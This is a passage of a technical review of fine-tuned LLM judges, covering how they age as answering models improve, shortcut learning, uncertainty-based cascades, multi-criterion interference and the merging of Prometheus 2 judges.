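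These figures are higher than PandaLM's accuracy on its own test, but the task was easier. People chose Llama 2 in 70, 68 and 56 pairs, so on the two smaller sizes a judge that always chose Llama 2 would have matched them almost as often as PandaLM did. Among the largest models, people chose Llama 1 in 34 pairs and PandaLM chose it in 20.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which kept the questions fixed and changed the models that answered them. Most of the results are on DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. One group of models, including Gemma 2 9B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. A stronger and mostly newer group, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%.

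Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, so a judge couldn't pick the correct one by recognizing a better model's style. The researchers trained judges on 70,000 such examples from either the weaker or the stronger group, with explanations written by GPT-4o. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct solution in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

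The table shows how judges trained with DPO performed on problems outside their training data. In the continued-training column, the judge learned from the weaker models' solutions first, then from the stronger models' solutions.

| Base model | Solutions judged | Before training | Trained on weaker | Continued on stronger | Trained on stronger only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weaker | 30.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
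| Llama-3.1-8B | Stronger | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Weaker | 33.8% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Stronger | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Weaker | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Stronger | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Every judge trained on the weaker models' solutions did worse on the stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all training methods. The untrained models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the stronger models' solutions, so part of the drop doesn't come from training. Stronger models' mistakes are probably harder to spot.

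A fairer measure of aging is how much a judge gains from training on up-to-date solutions. This gain was positive in every case and reached 7.6 points for Ministral-8B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO combined. Training on these stronger solutions changed performance on the weaker ones only slightly, from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1, so a developer who replaces an old judge with a refreshed one can usually use the new judge on older models too.

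Updating an old judge would take less compute than starting again, but on the stronger solutions, the updated judges scored 3.7 to 4.3 points lower than judges trained only on those solutions. The update didn't improve Ministral-8B at all. These results don't support Singh and colleagues' claim that the advantage of full retraining "largely disappears" when they update the old judge instead. The updated judges made only one pass through the new data, while the others made three, so longer training might close some of the gap.

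The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, where judges trained on weaker models' answers lost at most 1.8 points when judging stronger models' answers. But all the answers in the study came from models released between June 2024 and March 2025, so the study can't show how a critic from that period would do on answers from the models of late 2026.

### New questions

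Judges' scores fell more on new questions than on new models. Singh and colleagues tested their judges on new solutions to problems from the training set and on solutions to problems the judges had never seen. The best Mistral-24B judge scored 81.3% on the familiar problems and 71.1% on the unseen ones. Before training, the same model had scored about 38% on both, so the unseen problems were no harder.

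The judge had probably learned the answers to some of the training problems, which made wrong solutions to them easy to reject. This helps a developer who uses the judge on a fixed set of questions, but it inflates scores on any test that reuses training questions. Still, 71.1% is far above 38%, and most of what the judge gained from training carried over to new problems.

### A shortcut that disappears

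In these tests, performance fell by a few points or a few dozen. It can also collapse if a critic has learned a shortcut that exists only in its training data. In October 2026, Xu and Gao reported such a case in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. Their judges read a log of an AI agent's actions and name the step where it made the mistake that caused it to fail.

The logs came from an agent playing a text game in which it must find and move household objects. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. A careful judge would catch this mistake by comparing the claim with an earlier step, which records that the book isn't there.

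The mistakes in the benchmark were artificial. An instruction added at one step made the agent go wrong, and the run then continued. By accident, the steps after the mistake contained no written reasoning. The faulty step was therefore the last one with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs, so a program could find it without interpreting the text.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, twice each on these logs, producing four judges. All four found the mistake in 99.7% to 100% of runs they had not been trained on. GPT-4.1, without special training, found it in 58.8%, so even the smaller Qwen model would have appeared far better on a leaderboard.

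The researchers then filled the empty reasoning fields with plausible text about the task and left the mistake in place. The small fine-tuned judges lost 97.7 and 99.0 points and were almost always wrong. The larger ones lost 35.7 and 30.9. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0, and Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 before fine-tuning. The added text made the task slightly harder for all the models, but only the fine-tuned judges had relied on the fields being empty.

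The larger judges still found about two thirds of the mistakes, more than GPT-4.1 did. This doesn't show that they compared steps, because the wording of individual steps offered a second shortcut. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311 runs. The altered steps may have stated their mistakes unusually plainly, or the artificial instruction may have left traces in the wording.

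A second benchmark in the audit contains both inserted and natural mistakes. A classifier trained on the internal activations of Qwen3-8B found 77.8% of the inserted mistakes but only 30.9% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. Some of the classifier's gap comes from subject matter, since all the coding failures were inserted. Among failures of non-coding agents, the gap was only 8.5 points and could have been due to chance.

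The fine-tuning experiment used only the 311 runs of one agent and two model sizes, so it doesn't show how often critics learn such shortcuts. But many critics learn from artificial data. Prometheus's training data includes deliberately mediocre answers generated by GPT-4, and other developers prompt models to produce wrong judgments. A critic that has learned the traces in such data will pass a held-out test made the same way, because the test will contain the same traces.

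### Has the critic become a classifier?

Huang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to fine-tuning on a single task with a fixed prompt, which they argue turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. The model learns which features of its training examples go with each verdict and stops treating the prompt as an instruction. As evidence, they note that judges trained only to classify reached verdicts similar to those of a judge trained to generate text, and that critics kept their usual output order when asked to change it.

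If this explanation is right, more data of the same kind won't help, because the critic will only fit its one task more closely. The shortcut in the agent logs is a good example, because the judges had learned a rule that predicted the labels and training didn't require them to learn anything else.

The claim is too strong as a general account of fine-tuning. It implies that the critics lost an ability they once had, but the models they were built from were very poor judges. Wang and colleagues tested some of these models on PandaLM's human-labeled pairs, taking as each model's answer the verdict it assigned the highest probability. LLaMA-7B, the base for PandaLM, matched the human labels on 12.1% of pairs, and Vicuna-7B, the base for JudgeLM, on 15.9%. After fine-tuning, both critics reached nearly 70% in Huang and colleagues' tests. The two test procedures differ, but not by enough to explain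 the gap.

Later critics also improved on tasks their training data wasn't designed for. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that two critics from the company Skywork were more accurate than the Llama 3.1 models they were fine-tuned from, by 12.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.1 points at 70 billion. Some of Skywork's training data is private, so it may overlap with the benchmark's subjects. The mathematics judges in the shelf-life study are clearer evidence because they kept most of their gains on new problems and on solutions by new models.

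The early critics may therefore have been narrow because their training data were narrow and their base models weak. Auto-J, which was trained on two evaluation formats and 58 kinds of request, generalized across tests better than the others. Later developers have used much broader mixtures of evaluation tasks.

A stronger base model also helps because a critic that can't solve a problem has little to judge by except how the solutions look. Tan and colleagues had four chat models solve the problems in JudgeBench and also judge pairs of other solutions to them. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Training can still make up some of the difference. A Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B, which gives scores without explanations, judged 62.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 40.9% for the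 original chat model.

Reinforcement learning may also produce a less narrow critic, because the model doesn't have to copy a teacher's wording. LLaVA-Critic-R1's base model improved far more with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs. But reinforcement learning offers no obvious protection against shortcuts. If the faulty step is always the last one in the reasoning, a judge that always picks the last step will get the full reward.

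### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Instead of making the critic more general, a user can try to detect when it is out of its depth. In a method called CascadedEval, Huang and colleagues let the critic judge every case and send the half it is least sure about to GPT-4. They measure uncertainty by the average entropy of the critic's output,

*H* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *p*ₜ(*v*),

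where *T* is the number of tokens in the output and *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. If the critic gives one verdict a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy at that position is 0.06. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.67. The researchers then subtract the entropy of the base model on the same output, so that the measure reflects what the critic learned in fine-tuning.

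The uncertainty measure identified easier cases fairly well. On PandaLM's test set, JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the half with the lowest uncertainty, compared with 67.5% of a random half. Across four test sets, average accuracy was 69.7% for JudgeLM alone, 78.9% for GPT-4 alone and 77.5% for the cascade, which sent the most uncertain half of the cases to GPT-4. Sending a random half instead would have given about 74.3%, so selecting cases by uncertainty added about three percentage points.

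The cascade fails when a critic is confidently wrong. A judge that has learned a reliable shortcut may remain very sure of its verdicts after the shortcut stops working. Huang and colleagues did not test the cascade on LLMBar's misleading pairs. Sending half the cases to a company's model also gives up much of the privacy that leads people to use an open critic. A larger open model could replace GPT-4, or a person could judge the doubtful cases.

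### Critics and current general-purpose judges

The wins of PandaLM-70B and JudgeLM-33B over GPT-4 are now of historical interest, because general-purpose models have since improved greatly and the early critics did badly on harder material.

JudgeBench shows how far they fell behind. Tan and colleagues tested critics and prompted models on it up to early 2025.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
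| PandaLM-7B | Critic | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM-33B | Critic | 35.7% |
| Auto-J-13B | Critic | 36.6% |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | Critic | 40.3% |
| Skywork, 8B | Critic | 53.4% |
| Skywork, 70B | Critic | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted model | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Prompted model | 80.9% |

PandaLM scored so low partly for practical reasons. It called a tie in 479 of 700 judgments, although JudgeBench has no ties. It can also process only 2,048 tokens at once, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginning of many solutions. JudgeLM had the same limit, and its 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent verdicts on 59.7% of pairs when Tan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. The Skywork critics were inconsistent on fewer than 19%.

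Skywork's larger critic scored about the same as GPT-4o, but o3-mini, a general-purpose model that reasons before it answers, scored more than 23 points higher than both. The gap between critics and the best general-purpose models has probably grown since. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% in the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in those tests than in the table, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but subtracting ten points from Gemini's score would still leave it far above any critic listed here.

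Newer critics do better than those in the table, especially where the labels record human preferences instead of correct answers. In Lai and colleagues' tests on HelpSteer3, the open judge RM-R1 chose the response people preferred almost as often as GPT-5 did, but its explanations were worse.

For a user choosing a judge today, the useful comparison is between a critic and a current open general-purpose model of similar size, not between the critic and GPT-4. The general-purpose model offers the same privacy and stability, and it can score higher without any training as a judge, as Qwen3-VL-8B did against LLaVA-Critic on VL-RewardBench.

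## The argument that one judge of fixed size must trade objectives against each other

The early critics did badly on formats and criteria outside their training data. The obvious remedy is to train one judge on everything, but there is an argument that this can't fully succeed:

1. Evaluation tasks have different objectives, which sometimes conflict.
2. A general-purpose judge uses the same parameters for all of them.
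3. A model of fixed size has a fixed capacity.
4. Beyond some point, therefore, a gain on one objective costs accuracy on another.

If this is right, users with several evaluation tasks need either several specialist judges or a larger general one.

Researchers usually state the argument more loosely. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) comes closest, warning that training one reward model (a judge that outputs only a score) on several kinds of data "may cause its generalization performance to suffer from multi-task disturbance". The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) says that "a single model often struggles to comprehensively address the diverse requirements" of evaluation. Neither attributes the problem to a fixed number of parameters. *FairJudge* argues nearly the opposite, that judges' failures are "not merely a consequence of insufficient model capacity or data scale". It attributes them to developers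 not training judges directly in the behavior they want.

A judge can be good at one objective and poor at another. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini both scored 60.7 on knowledge questions from JudgeBench, but GPT-4o-mini was 10.8 points worse at detecting faulty logic and 15.4 points worse at keeping its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. On a harder benchmark, their knowledge scores differed by 28 points. The judge with the best overall score may therefore be the wrong choice for a user who cares about one kind of error. It is harder to establish that a judge of fixed size must get worse at one objective to get better at another.

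### When sharing parameters costs nothing

Let *L*ₖ(θ) be the average loss on objective *k* of a judge with parameters θ. Training on *K* objectives together minimizes a weighted sum,

*L*(θ) = *w*₁*L*₁(θ) + … + *w*_K *L*_K(θ),

where the positive weights set how much each objective counts. Let θ* be the parameters that minimize this sum, and let *m*ₖ be the lowest loss that a judge of the same size could reach on objective *k* if nothing else mattered. The shortfall on objective *k* is

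*s*ₖ = *L*ₖ(θ*) − *m*ₖ.

A shortfall can't be negative. If one setting of the parameters is best for every objective, it gives every term in the sum its lowest possible value, so θ* must match it on every term and every shortfall is zero. If no such setting exists, at least one shortfall is positive.

The trade-off appears in a judge with one parameter, θ, and two objectives, whose losses are (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². The first loss is lowest at θ = 1 and the second at θ = −1. With equal weights, the sum is lowest at θ = 0, where each loss is 1. Weights of ¾ and ¼ move the minimum to θ = 0.5, which lowers the first loss to 0.25 but raises the second to 2.25, as the argument predicts.

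Now suppose the judge has two parameters and the losses are (θ₁ − 1)² and (θ₂ + 1)². Setting θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1 makes both losses zero, so this judge has no trade-off even though its size is also fixed. The argument therefore also requires that no single setting of the judge's parameters is best for every objective. Even if that is true, the judge's shortfall on each objective may be too small to matter.

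### Conflicting criteria and the form of the judge

Two criteria can favor different answers even when one set of parameters can handle both. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives separate times for soft and hard yolks and for eggs straight from the fridge. Answer B is "About eight minutes." A is more accurate and B is more concise, so A gets 2 points for accuracy and 1 for concision, and B gets the reverse. The judge's prompt contains a flag *f*, which is 1 if it should assess accuracy and 0 if it should assess concision.

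One judge adds the flag *f* to a fixed weighting of the two qualities, so its score is 2 × accuracy + concision + *f*. Another uses the flag to weight the two qualities, so its score is *f* × accuracy + (1 − *f*) × concision.

| Judge and criterion | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, accuracy | 6 | 5 | A | Yes |
| Adding, concision | 5 | 4 | A | No |
| Multiplying, accuracy | 2 | 1 | A | Yes |
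| Multiplying, concision | 1 | 2 | B | Yes |

The flag raises both of the adding judge's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which score is higher. Different weights could make this judge choose B both times, but no weights can make its choice depend on the flag, so it gets at most one of the two cases right.

The multiplying judge gets both right and is the same size. Its score is concision + *f* × accuracy − *f* × concision, which has three terms with one coefficient each, like the adding judge's score. The adding judge therefore fails because of the form of its function, not its size. Attention layers in language models also multiply signals from different parts of the text, so a criterion in the prompt can change how much each quality counts.

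Even so, some real judges ignore much of the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote lists of requirements. They reversed the meaning of a requirement but left the chatbot's reply unchanged, so the verdict should also have reversed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for replies written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama.

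A classifier given only the text of the requirements, without the replies, could also predict the judge's verdicts better than chance. An added flag would have this effect in pointwise scoring because some wordings would raise the score of every reply, with no second answer to cancel the increase. But some requirements are harder to meet, which would also make verdicts predictable.

The same judge did poorly even when the criterion stayed fixed. Bagaria and colleagues replaced a reply written to meet a requirement with one written to violate it, and the verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. A conflict between objectives can't explain this, because each pair involved only one objective. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote the replies and the reversed requirements, so some of the pairs may be faulty. Bagaria and colleagues say the problem isn't capacity, but they tested only one size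 of judge, so their experiments can't show this.

### Four causes of a loss

There are at least four possible reasons why one judge trained on several objectives might be less accurate on some of them than specialist judges of the same size.

The developer may have asked for one overall score for conflicting qualities. If the prompt in the egg example doesn't name a criterion, any ranking will be wrong for some users, even if a far larger model produces it. Quan found that human annotators agreed more often about single qualities of a text, such as readability, than about which text was better overall.

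The judge may also have too little capacity for any setting of its parameters to do well on everything. Or a good setting may exist, but training may not reach it because of interference, where an update that helps with one objective undoes progress on another. LLaVA-Critic-R1's results depended on whether the model learned to judge before or after it learned to answer questions, although the size and data were the same.

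Finally, there may be too little data for each objective. If a fixed labeling budget is split evenly among ten objectives, each gets a tenth of the labels. This is a trade-off, but it comes from the budget, not the size of the model.

| Cause | What a developer would observe |
|---|---|
| One score for conflicting qualities | Naming the criterion in the prompt helps, but a larger model doesn't |
| Too little capacity | The judge fails even on its training examples, whatever the training method, and larger versions do better |
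| Interference during training | A different order or method helps, with the same size and data |
| Too little data per objective | The judge does well on training examples but not on new ones, and more labels help |

It is easier to show that limited capacity isn't causing a trade-off than to show that it is. If one judge matches every specialist of its size, that size is large enough for all their tasks. Failure to find such a judge could be due to poor training. Better results from a larger model don't prove that the smaller one lacked capacity either, because larger models often learn more from the same examples.

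Quan's evidence for "disturbance" comes from a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences about role-play, chitchat and creative text, first separately and then together. Training on all three lowered its accuracy from 56.7% to 52.0% on role-play, from 54.3% to 51.5% on chitchat and from 58.1% to 54.8% on creative text. Each task kept all its data, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the losses. Either too little capacity or interference between the tasks could explain them, and Quan tested only one size of model, so the results can't show which. The accuracies are also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had learned little about any of the tasks.

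The small model could do much better with narrower questions. When Quan trained LoRA adapters to judge single qualities of role-play, such as empathy, they reached 80% to 86% accuracy. These labels were easier to predict, though, because another language model supplied them and Quan dropped the pairs where that model's choice changed with the order of the answers.

In *FairJudge*, extra objectives seem to help. Its 8-billion-parameter judge was trained in three stages: first to follow rubrics, then to ignore superficial features such as length, and then to make its scores agree with its comparisons. The full judge agreed with people on 76.8% of PandaLM's test pairs. Leaving out any one stage lowered this to between 74.1% and 75.7%. However, an overall figure could hide a loss on one of the three objectives.

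A judge can also lose accuracy on a criterion when no other objective competed with that criterion in training. Huang and colleagues' critics became narrow after training on a single task. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested four specialized judges on criteria the researchers wrote themselves. All four did worse on average than Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model of similar size. Three could detect only undesired content, so the researchers couldn't test them on truthfulness.

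### Multi-Crit

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether judges can separate conflicting criteria. Its lead author, Tianyi Xiong, also led the work on LLaVA-Critic. The benchmark has 425 pairs of answers about images and 1,425 human verdicts, each on a single criterion. For open-ended questions, the criteria are completeness, visual grounding (use of details from the picture), factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning problems, they include logic and concision.

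In 315 of the 425 pairs, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other on a different criterion. This share doesn't show how common such conflicts are in practice, because the researchers deliberately kept pairs with them and removed pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best. Asked about one criterion at a time, it judged every criterion correctly for 32.8% of the open-ended pairs and 53.2% of the reasoning pairs. Its accuracy on single criteria was 69.7% for open-ended pairs and 80.9% for reasoning pairs. With about 3.3 criteria per pair, independent errors would leave about 30% and 49% of pairs completely right, slightly less than o4-mini achieved. Its low scores on whole pairs therefore don't by themselves show a trade-off.

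A judge that chose the same answer on every criterion, like the adding judge, could get at most 31.1% of the open-ended pairs and 13.5% of the reasoning pairs completely right, because the criteria conflict in the other pairs. On reasoning, o4-mini is far above this limit, so it must be using the criterion. Its open-ended result is only just above the limit, but it chose different answers on conflicting criteria in 64.6% of the pairs with conflicts. Xiong, Ge and colleagues call this measure trade-off sensitivity. It doesn't require the choices to be correct, so a judge that guessed could also score well.

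Critic training helped mainly with visual grounding. The table shows accuracy on reasoning problems for three judges and their shared base model.

| Model | Visual grounding | Concision | Average of five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base model | 46.9% | 65.1% | 55.3% |
| R1-Reward | 58.0% | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 53.1% | 55.1% | 53.2% |
| UnifiedReward | 64.2% | 54.1% | 59.5% |

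All three judges improved on grounding and got worse on concision. This looks like the predicted trade-off, but the judges had learned mainly from overall preferences and weren't trained to judge concision separately. Xiong, Ge and colleagues blame those overall labels and the small variety of prompts. UnifiedReward's trade-off sensitivity on reasoning fell from the base model's 66.1% to 22.0%, so it usually chose the same answer whatever the criterion. The samples are also small, with LLaVA-Critic-R1 gaining only five pairs on grounding and losing eleven on concision.

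The original LLaVA-Critic did no better. Its accuracy on single criteria averaged 45.7% for open-ended questions, down from its base model's 50.6%, and 47.2% for reasoning, up from 44.7%. When judging factual accuracy in open-ended answers, it scored 29.8%, well below both chance and the base model's 43.1%.

A model can get better at separating criteria without any change in its parameters. Reasoning before answering raised the trade-off sensitivity of InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, from 44.7% to 62.1% on open-ended questions and from 54.1% to 69.7% on reasoning problems. Reasoning also raised how often the model judged both of two conflicting criteria correctly, from 25.0% to 32.3% on open-ended questions and from 28.8% to 39.2% on reasoning problems. Its parameters could therefore support better judgments than it gave when it answered directly. The 38-billion-parameter version gained little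 from reasoning.

*JudgePanel* (2026) also suggests that size is often not what limits a judge. Its compact judge, which evaluates the answers from several perspectives before deciding, outscored every specialized judge in the comparison, including two with 70 billion parameters.

### Several criteria in one prompt

Users often want a judge to assess several criteria in one call, because that is cheaper than making a separate call for each. The criteria can then interfere with one another during judging, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

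Xiong, Ge and colleagues tested four models both ways. When a single prompt contained all the criteria and an instruction to treat each one independently, trade-off sensitivity fell in seven of eight cases.

| Judge | Open-ended, separate prompts | Open-ended, one prompt | Reasoning, separate prompts | Reasoning, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 38.8% | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 60.7% | 78.9% | 82.6% |
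| o4-mini | 64.6% | 58.7% | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5% | 62.6% | 75.9% | 56.9% |

In one example, a user asks for a man's age, as a single decade, and a description of his hair. The first answer puts him in his 30s but adds unsupported remarks about old-fashioned clothes. The second adds nothing unsupported but gives his age as "late 30s to early 40s". When o4-mini judged completeness and factual accuracy separately, it correctly preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for accuracy. When it judged them together, it preferred the first answer on both criteria, each time counting the vague age against the second.

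Combining criteria raised the share of pairs with every criterion right in four of the eight cases and lowered it in the other four. GPT-5 improved on both kinds of question, from 29.8% to 34.8% and from 45.2% to 47.6%. A judge that considers the criteria together may compare the answers more carefully, but it is also more likely to favor one answer across all of them.

*Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) found much larger losses in smaller judges. The judges compared answers to questions about charts for factual correctness and informativeness, and the study checked their verdicts against those of GPT-4o and the largest LLaVA-Critic. The last column of the table shows how often the judges' output followed the required format, for both scores and comparisons.

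| Judge | Accuracy, one criterion per prompt | Accuracy, both in one prompt | Correct format, both in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 72.1% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7% | 40.6% | 75.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 64.6% | 17.6% | 34.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, 3.8B | 47.0% | 46.7% | 92.3% |

LLaVA-Critic fell from first place to zero because it never produced an output that the researchers' program could read, so the result doesn't measure its ability to weigh two criteria. Size is probably not the cause. The largest LLaVA-Critic also failed to follow the combined instruction, while Phi-3.5-Vision scored almost as well as before with about half as many parameters as the 7B judges. Laskar and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models failed because their training data had no examples with several criteria. In support of this, an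 even smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, reached 46.9% after training on a few thousand combined examples.

Format errors explain less of Qwen2-VL-7B's drop in accuracy. Its accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 70.9% on informativeness, but from 60.1% to 10.4% on factual correctness. Only a quarter of its outputs had the wrong format, so most of the drop on factual correctness must have another cause. The judge may have chosen the more informative answer on both criteria, just as o4-mini chose the more complete one.

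### Long lists of requirements

Interference grows as the list gets longer. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts when it saw each requirement alone with its verdicts when it saw the whole list. On HealthBench, with up to ten requirements per conversation, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on every requirement in only 36% of conversations. It kept 88.7% of its individual verdicts, but the changes were spread across most conversations. Random variation explains little of this, because at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers repeated a test.

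Larger models were more consistent on HealthBench but not on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with scores from 0 to 4. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave the same score both ways 77.4% of the time on ResearchQA, compared with 72.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version. For the larger model, the average difference between the two scores grew from 0.20 points with two requirements to 0.36 with eight.

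The researchers reduced the interference without making the models larger or collecting new labels. The judge evaluates an answer against the whole list of requirements. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each passage of that evaluation with only the relevant requirement in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities toward the copy's, so each verdict depends less on the rest of the list. This training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's consistency on ResearchQA from 77.4% to 91.4%, and its average difference no longer grew with the number of requirements.

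The benefit also carried over to other data. After a 14-billion-parameter judge was trained on ResearchQA, its consistency on FLASK, a general set of instructions, rose from 72.2% to 82.0%. These results suggest that a lack of capacity is not the main cause, since models of the same size learned to keep the requirements separate.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When the 8-billion-parameter judge assessed whole lists of requirements on HealthBench, its agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1% after this training. Before the training, it had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when judging the whole list than when judging each requirement alone, perhaps because the other requirements sometimes supply useful context.

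In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on a still longer list, asking whether chatbot replies broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

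Depending on the judge, the rate of violations changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules when they appeared in the full list, and almost all the changes were toward leniency. Some of this leniency may be sensible. A judge considering only the rule "Be creative" could find that a plain factual reply breaks it, but nobody would want to penalize that reply. Leniency is more worrying for rules meant to be absolute, such as the rule about trying to prevent imminent harm.

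Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on a whole list of rules with the verdict implied by its separate decisions on each rule, where breaking one rule means breaking the list. The two verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this rise comes from how the measure works rather than from interference. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of its separate decisions, and these errors were independent, a faultless reply would appear to break at least one rule 2% of the time with two rules and 44% with 57.

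Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced the conflicts for three judges and increased them for two. Reinforcement learning worked better for Gemma-4-31B. When Liao and colleagues rewarded the model for overall verdicts that matched its own separate decisions, its rate of conflict fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge also wrote longer reasoning, about 2,200 tokens instead of 1,600.

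Rewriting the rules reduced conflicts even with the judge unchanged. The researchers used a language model to look for ambiguous cases and revise the rules, then chose the two best versions, which contained explicit priorities and exceptions. These removed the conflict in 17.8% and 21.4% of test cases and introduced a new one in 4.0%. Some of the original inconsistency therefore came from the list of rules, which didn't specify which rule should take priority when two conflicted.

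## Tests of shared, merged and separate judges

A developer with several evaluation tasks can train one judge on all of them, merge separately trained judges, keep the judges separate and send each case to the right one, or run several judges on every case and combine their scores. If a shared judge does worse than the alternatives, comparing these designs can help explain why. The cause may be a single score for conflicting qualities, too little capacity, interference between tasks during training, or too few labels for each task.

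### Merging a scoring judge and a comparing judge

The original Prometheus could score answers but was poor at comparing them. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) tried several ways to build a critic that does both. They reused the original training data, which has five answers to each of 20,000 instructions. Each set of five answers makes ten pairs, which gave them 200,000 comparisons. In each pair, the answer with the higher score was labelled the better one, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback on what the two answers had in common and how they differed.

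The scoring data and the comparison data therefore share their instructions, criteria and answers, and differ mainly in format. The base models were Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight expert networks in each layer and uses two of them for each token. The researchers trained one version of each model on scores alone, one on comparisons alone, and one on both (joint training).

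They also merged the two separately trained judges. In the simplest kind of weight merging, every parameter of the new judge is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters of the old ones:

θ = α θ_score + (1 − α) θ_pair,

where θ_score holds the parameters of the scoring judge, θ_pair holds those of the comparing judge, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If a parameter is 0.40 in the scoring judge and 0.60 in the comparing judge, α = 0.5 makes it 0.50. Averaging makes sense because both judges started from the same base model, so a given parameter probably still does a similar job in each. The released Prometheus 2 models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly discards some of the changes that fine-tuning made and enlarges the rest before combining them.

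The table gives the average correlation with GPT-4's scores over three scoring benchmarks, and the average accuracy against human choices over three comparison benchmarks.

| Training | Scoring, 7B | Comparing, 7B | Scoring, 8x7B | Comparing, 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparisons only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
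| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training made both models worse at scoring than training on scores alone. This is negative transfer, in which training on a second task hurts performance on the first. Their performance at comparing outputs hardly changed. A developer who had tried only joint training might have concluded that a model of this size can't both score and compare well.

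This conclusion would be wrong, because the merged judges have exactly as many parameters as the joint ones and did better in both formats at both sizes. Joint training therefore missed a better setting of the parameters. Lack of capacity can't explain the gap, and neither can lack of data, since the joint and merged judges learned from the same two datasets.

Interference is the most likely remaining cause, but there are others. If the joint run used both datasets in full, two thirds of its examples were comparisons, so the training loss gave more weight to comparing than to scoring. A different mixture might have recovered some of the lost scoring ability. The results also come from new data, so the merged judge may fit its training examples less closely than the joint judge and generalize better.

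With the larger model, merging two judges surprisingly produced one that compared answers more accurately than either. Training on scores alone made the model ten points less accurate at comparing, and training on comparisons alone made it less than one point more accurate. The merger of these two judges was 4.6 points more accurate than the untrained model.

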